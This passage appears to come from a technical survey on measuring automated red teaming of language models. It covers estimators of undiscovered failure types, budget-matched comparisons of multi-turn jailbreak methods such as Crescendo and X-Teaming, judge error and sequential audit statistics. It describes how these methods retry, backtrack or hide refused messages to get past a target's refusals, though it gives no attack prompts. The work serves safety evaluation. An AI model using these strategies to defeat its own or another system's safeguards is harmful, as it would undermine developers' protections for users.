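Suppose 100 runs, each with a randomly chosen strategy, reveal nine failure types exactly once each. The estimated chance that the next run reveals a new type is 9 / 100, or 9%. If the tester then does 300 more runs with its most successful strategy and keeps producing a failure it has already seen several times, the estimate falls to 9 / 400, or about 2%. But the next run with a random strategy still has about a 9% chance of revealing a new type. If the tester instead avoids every failure type it has found, each type's count stays at one, and the estimate remains high even when there are no new types left to find.

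Software testers have met this problem with *fuzzers*, programs that feed generated inputs to other software and often favour inputs similar to those that revealed something new. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing like the discovery of species, found that the bias from such feedback shrank as discoveries slowed down. The bias may therefore matter less in long tests, but this may not hold for a language-model tester, which can change its approach much more abruptly than a fuzzer.

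*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points to a correction from ecology, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives more weight to observations that the sampling method was unlikely to include. The estimator requires the probability of including each observation, which a tester that improvises its messages normally doesn't know.

A simpler solution is to set aside some runs to estimate coverage. The tester first runs an adaptive search of any length and lists the failure types it finds. It then draws 200 new runs from a fixed source and counts those that show a failure type not on the list. If there are four, an estimated 2% of runs from that source show a type the search missed, with a standard error of one percentage point.

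The estimate is the chance that a user encounters an unlisted failure only if the conversations come from real users. If they come from a tester model, it is the chance that this model produces one, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out in their comparison of users with fuzzers.

### Comparing the catches of two testers

*Capture–recapture* estimates how many failure types exist from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, that share should match the tagged share of the whole population. If one tester finds 12 failure types, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain undiscovered.

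The method assumes that every type of failure is equally easy to find, which is unrealistic for a language model. Suppose there are six obvious types that both testers always find and 30 obscure ones that each tester has a one-in-six chance of finding. Each tester finds 11 types on average, with an overlap of about 6.8, so the method estimates a total of about 18 when the true total is 36. Two testers built on the same language model would probably overlap more, which would lower the estimate further.

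With a single tester, *Chao's estimator* estimates that at least *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) failure types remain unseen, where *f*₁ is the number of types seen once and *f*₂ is the number seen twice. For example, six types seen once and three seen twice suggest at least six unseen types. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this ratio in a search for better prompts and cautions that the estimate covers only what that sampling process could eventually find.

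No published study seems to have applied these estimates to adaptive multi-turn red teaming. The closest is *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which bounds the total probability of failures that testing has not yet revealed when the tests are independent samples representative of use after release. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) does something similar for machine-learning systems in sensors, but also counts situations that appeared too rarely for the system to be reliable in them.

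*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of known failure types grows only with the logarithm of the number of failures observed, so going from 100 failures to 1,000 would add no more types than going from 10 to 100. Nobody has yet plotted this discovery curve for one fixed application, as the paper acknowledges. A team with a large collection of labelled failures could do so by counting the types in random subsets of increasing size.

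### How the search methods compare

The measured results below come from different targets and use different definitions of the space of failures, so the rows can't be ranked. The last column lists what can be inferred from each method's design.

| Method | Measured | By design |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Against Llama-3-70B, the exploring version of Zymet and colleagues succeeded with 1,321 different requests, random choice with 864 | Can't go beyond the listed strategies, and usually earns the same reward for a repeated failure |
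| Tree search | Tree of Attacks reached 26% to 42% of the cells of Munshi and colleagues | Surviving branches often share their opening turns |
| Trained testers | On one task, a tester of Huang and colleagues used a single pattern for each target | Training reinforces whatever worked first |
| Fixed item banks | *MultiBreak* has 26 topics, but two classes of strategy make up 91% of it | Coverage is known in advance and can't grow during the test |
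| Quality-diversity search | Reached 36% to 72% of the cells of Munshi and colleagues | Seeks variety only in the features that someone chose |

Several of these weaknesses come from the reward rather than the type of search. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes Good-UCB, a bandit that applies the Good–Turing estimate to each source separately and picks the source with the highest upper confidence bound on what remains unseen. Suppose strategy A has produced 20 failures in 50 runs, all of one type, and strategy B has produced five failures in 50 runs, all of different types. An ordinary bandit chooses A because its success rate is 40%, against 10% for B. Good-UCB chooses B because its estimated chance of producing a new type of failure is 10%, against zero for A. The estimate is valid here as long as each strategy generates its runs in the same way throughout.

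Every method also has to divide its budget between looking for new failures and confirming old ones. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) sent each of 384 attacks 50 times to measure how reliably it worked. With the same 19,200 queries, they could have tried 19,200 different attacks once each.

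## Efficiency: comparing methods at the same number of queries

If one tester sends 50 messages per goal and another sends 10, the first will usually succeed on more goals even if its method is no better. Published comparisons often use different judges as well, and both differences can change how the best-known multi-turn methods rank.

### Five methods that follow rules

These methods need no training. A language model writes the messages, and hand-written rules determine whether to continue, retry, go back or restart. The table describes them as Zhang and colleagues implemented them in MT-JailBench, their framework for testing multi-turn methods part by part.

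| Method | Plan | Messages | Rule after each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | One, fixed | Written in response to the replies | Retry a refused message, otherwise continue |
| Chain of Attack | One, fixed | Written ahead, revised on a retry | Continue if the reply is closer to the goal than both the previous reply and a reply given without the history; go back if it is further away than both; otherwise retry |
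| Foot-In-The-Door | One, fixed | Written ahead | After a refusal, repair the last exchange or insert an intermediate message |
| ActorBreaker | Several, generated | Written ahead, revised on a retry | Retry a refused message; after the last turn, restart with another plan |
| X-Teaming | Several, generated | Written in response to the replies | Continue only if the score beats the best so far, otherwise revise and retry; after the last turn, restart with another plan |

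Methods with several plans can quickly use up a large query budget. *X-Teaming* (2025) reports a success rate of 70.7% in one test on a safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B. The tester had ten plans of seven turns each, which allows up to 70 messages per goal before the tester revises any of them.

### The same methods on two budgets

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published results for all five methods on the same 159 harmful goals from HarmBench. With the large budget, each method kept its original settings and had up to 50 exchanges with the target per goal. With the small budget, it had at most ten exchanges and no restarts. Conversations lasted at most five turns in both cases. The researchers scored the results first with the judge that each method normally uses, and then by counting a success only if three judges agreed. These are the success rates on GPT-5:

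| Method | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, all judges | Small budget, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack succeeds more than three times as often as Crescendo in the first column, but in the last column Crescendo does better than Chain of Attack, and X-Teaming does best. X-Teaming succeeds on only 11 more of the 159 goals than Crescendo, which could be chance. Under the last column's conditions, Crescendo came first and X-Teaming second on the other three targets, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models.

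The small query budget mainly affects methods that restart or backtrack. ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes when it had one plan instead of five. Crescendo's results hardly changed, because its rules let it use extra messages only to reword a refused one.

Foot-In-The-Door's success rate depends far more on the judge than on the query budget. The small budget lowered it by 6 points, and the stricter scoring lowered it by 59. Scoring the same replies with Foot-In-The-Door's own judge gave more than twice as many successes as scoring them with Chain of Attack's judge, so a judge built for one method may overstate that method's success.

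The stricter scoring has biases too. All three judges are the same model, GPT-4o, with different instructions, so they may share mistakes. Requiring all three to agree also misses real failures. If each judge detects 90% of failures and their errors are independent, all three will detect only 73%. A method that stops when its own lenient judge reports a success also doesn't use its remaining queries to look for a result the other judges would accept. Chain of Attack might do better than 11.3% if a stricter judge guided it.

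The budgets may not be quite equal either. Chain of Attack needs an extra reply from the target, generated without the conversation history, for its comparison, and Foot-In-The-Door tries out its opening message in advance. The limit on exchanges doesn't seem to include these messages.

### Which parts of a method matter

Zhang and colleagues replaced parts of Crescendo one at a time to isolate their effects, with GPT-4o as the target and up to 20 exchanges per goal. Replacing the part that writes the messages lowered success the most. Changing how the tester revises messages, or how it decides when to retry, had a moderate effect. A tester that combined parts of two methods beat both originals on 19 of 21 targets.

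They also compared two sources of variety. One tester used Crescendo's single plan in every run, with some randomness in the wording, while the other used a new X-Teaming plan each time. After 15 runs per goal, the two had similar success rates, and the single plan had most of its successes in the first few runs. The new plans produced more varied opening messages, but averaged over whole conversations, the messages varied about equally from run to run with either tester. Success here means reaching more of the 159 goals, so this is only weak evidence about which tester finds more failure types.

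### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success rates often can't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A claim that one method is better, or one target safer, is about more than the runs in the test. It generalises from them, as a medical trial generalises from its patients.
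2. A success rate is therefore an estimate of an underlying probability. The definition of that probability includes the range of goals, the conditions of the test, the true standard of success, and the *aggregation*, which is the rule for turning several attempts at one goal into a single result.
3. Two success rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the probabilities they estimate. Comparing the best of 50 attempts with a single attempt is like comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More data won't help.
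4. Even if the definitions match, each rate must be a valid measurement. The requests in the test have to represent the intended goals, and the judge has to make errors at the same rates on both sides, unless the researchers correct for the difference.

A higher success rate doesn't by itself show that a method is better or a target less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of failures. A tester who wants one failure can use it no matter how many attempts it took to find.

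The fourth premise is easy to violate. One collection of 160 supposedly harmful requests has ten about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked these ten against the policy they were meant to break and found that complying would clearly break it in only one case, so a target that answers the other nine isn't necessarily unsafe.

Success rates are also hard to compare across topics, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. EvoFlint's plans succeeded on 91% of cybercrime goals and on none of the chemical and biological ones, but some of that gap may come from differences in how demanding the requests were.

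### What repeated tries do to a success rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

best-of-*k* success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | 100% |

The last column comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, which optimises a string of text added to the request. But Generation Exploitation's figure is for the best of 392 replies per request, eight from each of 49 settings of the target, while GCG's is for a single reply. Red-Bandit's ten-attempt scores may not be comparable with single-attempt scores for the same reason.

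The formula assumes that all goals are equally hard. Suppose single attempts succeed 20% of the time on average. If every goal has a 20% chance, 49 attempts per goal will succeed on practically all of them. If a fifth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, 49 attempts per goal will succeed on only 20% of them, the same as one attempt. By Jensen's inequality, putting the average chance into the formula gives the highest best-of-*k* success rate possible for that average. Repetition alone could explain a result below this ceiling, but falling below it doesn't prove that repetition was the cause.

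Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they reran the Llama 2 experiment. Raising the temperature, which makes the target's choice of words more random, left single-attempt success at about 20% except at the highest settings. Best-of-49 success still rose, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

Repeating the same request is a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier evaluation with about 50 attempts per request, the best of 17 published methods reached 88% on that model, and most of the others reached less than 60%.

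However, the two evaluations used different judges, and repetition gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm, as it does in a tree search. The 83% may therefore be too high.

The benefit of more queries also depends on how the tester varies its attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), going from one query to 100 with one kind of variation raised the success rate against one defence by 62 percentage points. When the tester only altered individual characters, the same increase in queries added 3 points. A baseline should therefore specify how its attempts differ as well as how many there are.

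### When the judge errs unevenly

Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real failures that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. For single attempts, the expected result is

reported rate = *t* · α + *f* · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two targets that both fail half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. If the judge flags 90% of the first target's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless replies, the measured success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%. If the figures for the second target are 76% and 16%, the measured rate is 46%. The first target appears 14 points worse, even though the two are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

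If the tester knows both error rates, it can recover the true rate:

α = (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

For the first target, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of replies from each target, and from each method too if the comparison is between methods.

False alarms matter most when a target rarely fails. If the true failure rate is 1% and the judge flags 90% of failures and 2% of harmless replies, the measured rate is 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged replies are harmless.

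Changing the judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge put a method's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model judge put the same method's success rate at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

### Do extra turns help, or only give extra tries?

A five-turn conversation gives the target five opportunities to fail, so it should succeed more often than a single message even if earlier turns don't influence later ones. For example, *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success on 86% of goals within five turns and on 35% with one. It attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback from the replies. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed on up to 88% of goals, so repetition could explain the whole difference.

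One way to isolate the effect of turns is to send the same content both in a single message and split across several. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) did this with eight models in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* and labelled the results by hand. The whole prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split ones 24.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

But different prompts succeeded in each format. Of the successful prompts on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% only when whole. On GPT-3.5, a third worked only when whole and none worked only when split. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that developers need to test both formats.

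Some of this mismatch would occur even if the format made no difference. If every prompt works half the time in either format and the tester tries it once in each, about two-thirds of the prompts that work at least once will work in only one format. The Claude percentages could also come from as few as 12 successful prompts, with five that worked only when split and one that worked only when whole.

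Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, worked in the opposite direction, taking 537 conversations in which human testers had succeeded and merging each tester's messages into one prompt, using three fixed layouts. On four targets, the merged prompts beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. That figure counts the best of the three layouts, which gives the merged version three tries against one. Individually, the layouts beat the conversations in six of 12 comparisons, and in two of 12 when only the judge's top score counted as a success.

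The merged prompts also contain messages that people had found through conversation. So the study shows that a single message can often reproduce a known failure, but it doesn't show that a tester could have found that failure without a conversation.

More recent tests on ordinary use also find small average effects and large differences between models. *DailySafe* (2026) merged everyday conversations containing text and images into single requests. The average safety score across 16 models fell by 1.2 points, with seven models scoring higher and nine lower. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 9.4 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 6.5. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), rankings from single-turn and multi-turn tests had a correlation of 0.73, and one model moved from sixth place to first.

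These studies test the format with fixed messages. The case for conversation is stronger when the tester can adapt. OpenAI compared two ways of using the same number of queries to test whether a model keeps to its higher-priority instructions. The tester either made independent attempts or saw the result of each attempt before making the next. Seeing the results led to a higher success rate, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. This is good evidence that feedback helps, but not that extra turns do, because the test was multi-step rather than multi-turn. The tester was refining an attack for a fixed place in the target's input.

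The tester in *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) removes refused messages from the conversation so that the target no longer reads them, but keeps its own record of them. It had an ASR of 51.1%. Without the record, the ASR was 36.1%, hardly better than the 35.6% it had when refused messages stayed in the conversation. Removing the messages therefore made little difference unless the tester could still learn from them.

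Wei and colleagues replayed only the last message of successful two-turn conversations, and it was enough in 54% of cases for one method and 64% for another. In the remaining cases, the first turn may have mattered, or the replay may have failed by chance.

They also found that keeping old context can make further turns less effective. They gave unsuccessful five-turn conversations another five turns. For X-Teaming, continuing from the end raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 points over six targets. Returning to the highest-scoring turn raised it by 10.5 points, and returning to that turn with only the history needed to reproduce its score raised it by 17.4 points.

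But finding the shortest sufficient history also takes messages. Replaying the last one, two, three and four messages of a five-message history takes ten messages, which the five extra turns don't appear to include. The advantage would be smaller at equal budgets.

Carrying over context from earlier turns plausibly helps against some targets and for some goals. *MultiBreak* found that scripted conversations beat single messages when each got one attempt, but it selected conversations in a way that favoured that result. In the study by Huang and colleagues, testers trained to send one message often did better than those trained to send two. The evidence that feedback helps the tester is much more consistent than the evidence that a longer conversation weakens the target.

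### Conversing only where a single message failed to work

A tester can save messages by trying a single prompt for each goal and continuing the conversation only if that prompt fails. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) used this design with 989 prompts about financial misconduct. If at least two of three judge models rated the first answer harmful, the test of that goal ended. Otherwise, another model continued the conversation for up to four more rounds, with feedback from the judges after each reply.

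Nemotron-3-Nano-30B failed on 53.3% of the single prompts and on 95.9% by the fifth round. Testing ended early for most goals, so it took an average of 1.9 messages per goal, compared with five if every conversation had run its full length.

The cumulative figure doesn't show how much each round added, so the next table gives the share of the *remaining* goals on which the target failed in each round.

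| Target | Single prompt | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 53% | 49% | 54% | 44% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59% | 14% | 21% | 16% | 15% |

If every round were an independent try, these shares should fall over time, because the easiest goals would drop out first. For the Qwen model, the share stays roughly level after the first prompt, so the later messages were probably more effective. The growing conversation or the tester's use of the judges' feedback could explain this.

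Dimino and colleagues did not include a control that would distinguish the two. The first stage used a fixed list of prompts, while a strong language model wrote the later messages, so the stages differ in more than the number of turns.

A suitable control would split the remaining goals at random. The tester would continue the conversation for half of them and, for the other half, send the same number of messages, each in a fresh conversation, while keeping notes on the earlier replies and the judges' feedback. For Nemotron, 462 goals remained after the first stage, or 231 per group. The conversations succeeded on 91% of these goals. If the fresh messages succeeded on 80%, the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors.

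A two-stage test suits a developer who wants to find a failure for as many goals as possible. It is less suitable for comparing single prompts with conversations, because it never tries a conversation on goals where the single prompt worked.

### What a fair comparison reports

For each method, readers need to know:

- the number of messages the target received per goal, including retries, side questions and abandoned branches, with training messages listed separately
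- the success rate at several budgets, next to that of plain repetition with the same number of messages
- the version and settings of the target, and whether the tester could rewind
- how the researchers chose the goals, and how many there were
- the judge's instructions, and its error rates for each target and method

Results at several budgets matter because a single budget can hide a difference between methods. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), ten attempts per goal were enough to succeed on all 50 goals against Qwen3 8B and on 96% of them against Llama 3.1 70B, and doubling the attempts changed little. At 20 attempts, a better method could have scored at most slightly higher on these targets.

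An average number of attempts should include the goals on which the method never succeeded. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) counts the full budget for each of those goals. Suppose the budget is five attempts, and a method works on the first attempt for 10% of goals and never works for the rest. Averaging over only the successes gives one attempt, which makes the method look efficient. The average over all goals is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6 attempts.

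*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps each method's original settings in its main comparison instead of giving every method the same budget, because a common limit could change how a method is meant to work. A method that depends on restarts, for instance, is effectively a different method without them. The paper plots success against the average number of tokens used, which is a reasonable alternative but gives only one point per method. A curve for each method would also show which is better at a given token budget.

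Hours of work and total cost are more useful than the number of messages for comparing programs with human testers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that programs often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people, yet may still be more efficient in time or in the number of failures found. People in open contests also vary greatly in skill, so their average success rate may be a poor guide to what an expert could do.

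## Statistical tests that stay valid when the tester adapts

Comparing methods at several budgets assumes that the tester fixed the budgets in advance. Testers often prefer to stop as soon as the results look clear, and to choose each run based on earlier ones. Both practices save messages, but they invalidate ordinary p-values and confidence intervals.

### Why ordinary p-values fail

Suppose the hypothesis is that at least 95% of a model's replies are safe, and each run consists of one message and one reply. The p-value is the probability that a model with exactly 95% safe replies would fail at least as often as the tested model did. If the tester fixes the number of runs in advance and rejects the hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, they will wrongly reject it for such a model at most 5% of the time.

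Suppose the tester instead computes the p-value after every run and stops at the first value below 0.05. The tester will stop if there are two failures by the seventh run, three by the 16th or four by the 28th. A model exactly at the limit meets one of these conditions 9% of the time, and a tester who sets no maximum number of runs is certain to reject it eventually.

Statisticians call this problem *optional stopping*. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect. Testing once, at the end, gave a false positive in 5.1% of trials. Testing up to 100 times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave a false positive in 37.6% of trials.

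Choosing the next case based on past results also distorts the averages. Suppose a strategy works half the time, and the tester tries it once and then again only if it worked. The recorded success rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which averages 37.5%. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021) explains that any bandit that learns from its results makes the arms' averages biased and dependent on one another.

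Picking out the most striking result can make a strategy look more effective than it is. If each of 20 strategies has a true success rate of 5% and the tester tries each one ten times, there is a 21% chance that at least one succeeds three or more times. Tested on its own against a 5% success rate, that strategy would have a p-value of about 0.01 or less.

### Wald's test and testing by betting

In 1945 Abraham Wald published a test for data that arrive one observation at a time. It compares two hypotheses by their *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the results under one divided by their probability under the other. The tester updates the ratio after each observation and stops when it crosses an upper or a lower limit.

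The example tests the hypothesis that 95% of replies are safe against the rival hypothesis that only 80% are. A failure has a probability of 0.20 under the rival and 0.05 under the hypothesis being tested, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 4. Each safe reply multiplies it by 0.80 / 0.95, or 0.842. The table shows five runs, starting from a ratio of 1.

| Run | Reply | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|
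| 1 | Safe | 0.84 |
| 2 | Failure | 3.4 |
| 3 | Failure | 13.5 |
| 4 | Safe | 11.3 |
| 5 | Failure | 45.4 |

For a 5% error rate, the tester can reject the hypothesis once the ratio reaches 1 / 0.05 = 20. Three failures in five runs are enough to reject it, while two in five give a ratio of only about 9.6.

*Testing by betting* interprets the ratio as money. The tester starts with one unit and stakes all their money on each run, at odds that would be fair if exactly 95% of replies were safe. In that case, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the tester expects to break even. If the model is safer, the tester expects to lose money. A large gain is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

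The running total is an *e-process*: it never goes below zero, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the tester stops. *Ville's inequality* turns this into an error limit:

*P*(the e-process ever reaches 1 / α) ≤ α

If the hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable, so a tester who starts with 1 unit can't expect to finish with more than 1. The total therefore reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, since a tester who stopped there would otherwise expect to finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit. In the example, the total for a model exactly at the limit reaches 20 within 28 runs 2% of the time, compared with 9% for the repeated p-value.

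The argument also allows the tester to choose each run freely. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026), in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, prove this for a tester who picks one of several arms at each step. If the hypothesis is true of every arm, then whichever arm the past results lead the tester to pick, the expected multiplier is at most 1:

E[new total | past] = old total × E[multiplier | past] ≤ old total

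The tester must place each bet before seeing the reply, and must count every bet. No method that avoids e-processes gives a strictly better test. In *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) proved that any method that stays valid whenever the tester stops either uses a fair betting process, explicitly or implicitly, or can be matched or beaten by one that does.

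This freedom makes the tests less sensitive. When the reading app did have a small effect, the e-processes of Patra and Jha detected it in 17% to 21% of trials by the time each group had 200 pupils. A conventional test planned for exactly 200 pupils per group would have detected it in 52%.

A poor choice of bet can keep the test from rejecting even when the failure rate is above the limit. With the bet on 80%, if the target fails 20% of the time, the total grows by about 15% per run and reaches 20 after about 21 runs. If the target fails 10% of the time, which is twice the limit, the total tends to shrink, so the test may never reject. The tester can instead re-estimate the failure rate before each run and bet on the new estimate.

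### The model's hypothesis and the auditor's hypothesis

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues apply these ideas to AI testing in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (May 2026). They consider an auditor who chooses every test case based on earlier results and can stop at any time. Such an auditor can't estimate the model's average performance, so Zhou and colleagues ask what the auditor can establish instead and define two hypotheses.

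*The model's hypothesis* is that the model has no sizeable weak spot. Take a reference population, such as the questions that users ask. Let μ(*S*) be the share of this population in subgroup *S*, and *V*(*S*) the model's average score on it. The hypothesis is

*V*(*S*) ≥ *q* for every subgroup with μ(*S*) ≥ ε

where *q* is the required score and ε the smallest subgroup that counts. In each round, the auditor picks a subgroup of at least that size, draws a case from it at random and bets that the model will do worse than *q*. If the bets bring the total to 20, the auditor rejects the hypothesis. It doesn't need to establish which subgroup is the worst, or how bad it is.

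*The auditor's hypothesis* is that this auditor's strategy will find a weak spot within a budget of *m* cases. More exactly, every subgroup the auditor picks will score below *q* from some case onward, and that case will come no later than the *m*-th. Rejecting this hypothesis means the model has passed the audit.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a valid test has little chance of passing a model early. Before case *m*, the last in the budget, the test's chance of rejecting the auditor's hypothesis is at most the error rate, even when the hypothesis is false. This is because an auditor who will find a weak spot only at case *m* can pick exactly the same subgroups until then as one who never will, so a test that often passed the model early in one situation would pass it just as often in the other. With a budget of 40 and an error rate of 5%, even 39 correct answers in a row are therefore not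 enough evidence to pass the model.

The auditor's test starts at case *m*, with bets that the model will do *better* than *q*. If *q* is 85% and the bet is on 95%, passing takes at least 27 correct answers from there. Both tests can use the full 5% error rate, because at most one of the two hypotheses can be true.

Both can be false, however, because the model may have a weak spot that this auditor won't find. Zhou and colleagues prove that this gap closes as the budget grows without limit if the auditor is *consistent*, meaning that the subgroups it picks eventually score below *q* whenever a weak spot exists. Passing such an audit would certify the model for every sizeable subgroup.

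Random sampling can be consistent when combined with a suitable statistical model of where the system fails, but a red-teaming program is not consistent if it settles on one pattern, as the trained testers of Huang and colleagues did. The theorem also does not specify how large the budget has to be.

### The simulated audit and the clinical notes

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated whether a model answered each of 448 graduate-level science questions correctly. The required score was 85%, and a subgroup counted only if it contained at least 5% of the questions. In three versions, the model was weak at chemistry. Its chemistry accuracy was 25–40% in the first, 50–75% in the second and 60–77% in the third, varying within each range by the question's education level. In a fourth version, the model had no weak spot. They simulated 100 audits for each setting, with up to 250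 questions per audit.

The adaptive auditor didn't know the subject labels. It trained small neural networks on the text of the questions to predict where the model would fail, and retrained them after every answer. Early bets, made before the networks have learned much, can lose most of the stake. In the earlier example, 20 safe replies in a row reduce the total from 1 to 0.03. The most sensitive test therefore divided its initial money among many possible starting points and kept revising its estimate of the failure rate.

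With this test, the adaptive auditor detected the weak spots much more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans. An auditor who knew the weak subgroup from the start could reject the model's hypothesis after 15 to 25 questions. No method reported a weak spot when there was none.

The fixed plans often passed models that were weak at chemistry. These passes correctly indicated that the auditor's strategy had failed to find the weakness, which is more likely when the strategy is poor. But a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the model was sound.

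The experiment was also easy in two respects. Chemistry made up 42% of the questions, far more than the 5% minimum. In the weakest version, the model could have scored at most 75% on the whole set, so a tester could have detected the problem without looking for subgroups. When the model had no weak spot, its accuracy was above 85% for every type of question, so the false-alarm check didn't include a model that is sound on average in each subgroup but fails on particular questions within it.

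The other main experiment used real errors from a language model that had extracted information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. People had labelled the same notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but only 58% when identifying high-priority patients. It fell below the required score of 83% in 11 of the 28 categories.

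Zhou and colleagues ran 40 audits with up to 400 comparisons each. The same test was again the most sensitive of those that used the adaptive auditor. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it. Each category made up 3.6% of the comparisons, so a single weak category would have fallen below the 5% minimum. The hypothesis about the model was false because several weak categories together met that minimum.

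### The run as the unit of evidence

These experiments used single answers. To apply the method to conversations, the tester has to bet once per run instead of once per turn.

Suppose that in 5% of five-turn conversations every reply from the second turn on is unsafe, and all other replies are safe. Then 4% of replies are unsafe, so the hypothesis that at least 95% are safe is true. A tester who bets on each turn as in the earlier example will still reject it at least 14% of the time, because one bad conversation among the first three is enough to push the total past 20. The odds are calculated as if the chance of an unsafe reply were at most 5% on every turn, but after the first unsafe reply it is 100% for the rest of that conversation.

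If the test places one bet per run, its hypothesis must also be about runs. Tao and colleagues stress that the average failure rate per turn is a different statistic from the share of conversations with a failure. In this example the two are close, at 4% and 5%. If the same number of unsafe replies were spread over as many conversations as possible, 20% of conversations would contain one.

Betting on every turn is valid for testing the stricter hypothesis that the next reply is at least 95% likely to be safe *whatever the history*. A skilled tester could probably refute this for most chatbots, but that would only show that some history makes the target unreliable. Even if the hypothesis were true, it would guarantee only about a 60% chance that every reply in a ten-turn conversation is safe. This bound shrinks exponentially with the number of turns, and *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for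 LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on it by grouping similar conversation states.

Information must not carry over from one run to the next, as with a bandit that counts each run as one pull. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this condition memoryless sampling in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*.

The program that plays the user should also stay the same throughout the test. If it improves, a scenario that led to failure in 3% of runs at the start might lead to failure in 10% by the end, and the hypothesis would no longer refer to a single failure rate. The tester can still choose scenarios adaptively, and the program can still respond to the target within each run.

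A sequential test can also help decide, during a run, when to abandon an AI agent's attempt at a task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this using a judge's score for every step. Because the scores within one attempt depend on one another, the method learns from complete attempts how scores typically develop in successes and in failures. It needs at least 59 successful attempts to set a threshold that limits false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence. On one dataset, the method kept up to 90% of an agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

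A red teamer could use the same method to drop unpromising conversations while limiting how often it drops one that would have led to a failure. But this guarantee assumes that new conversations resemble those used to set the threshold, and they would soon differ as the tester adapts.

### Conversations outside the reference population

The hardest condition for a red teamer to meet is that each case be a random draw from a sizeable subgroup of the reference population. Suppose emergencies make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations and the chatbot fails in 3% of them, which is below the 5% limit. A tester writes an elaborate emergency scenario in which the chatbot fails 60% of the time. Five runs of this scenario have a 68% chance of producing at least three failures and pushing the total past 20. The tester would then reject the claim that the chatbot is at least 95% safe in every sizeable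 subgroup, even if that claim is true. The failures are real, but they come from one scenario that users may never bring up.

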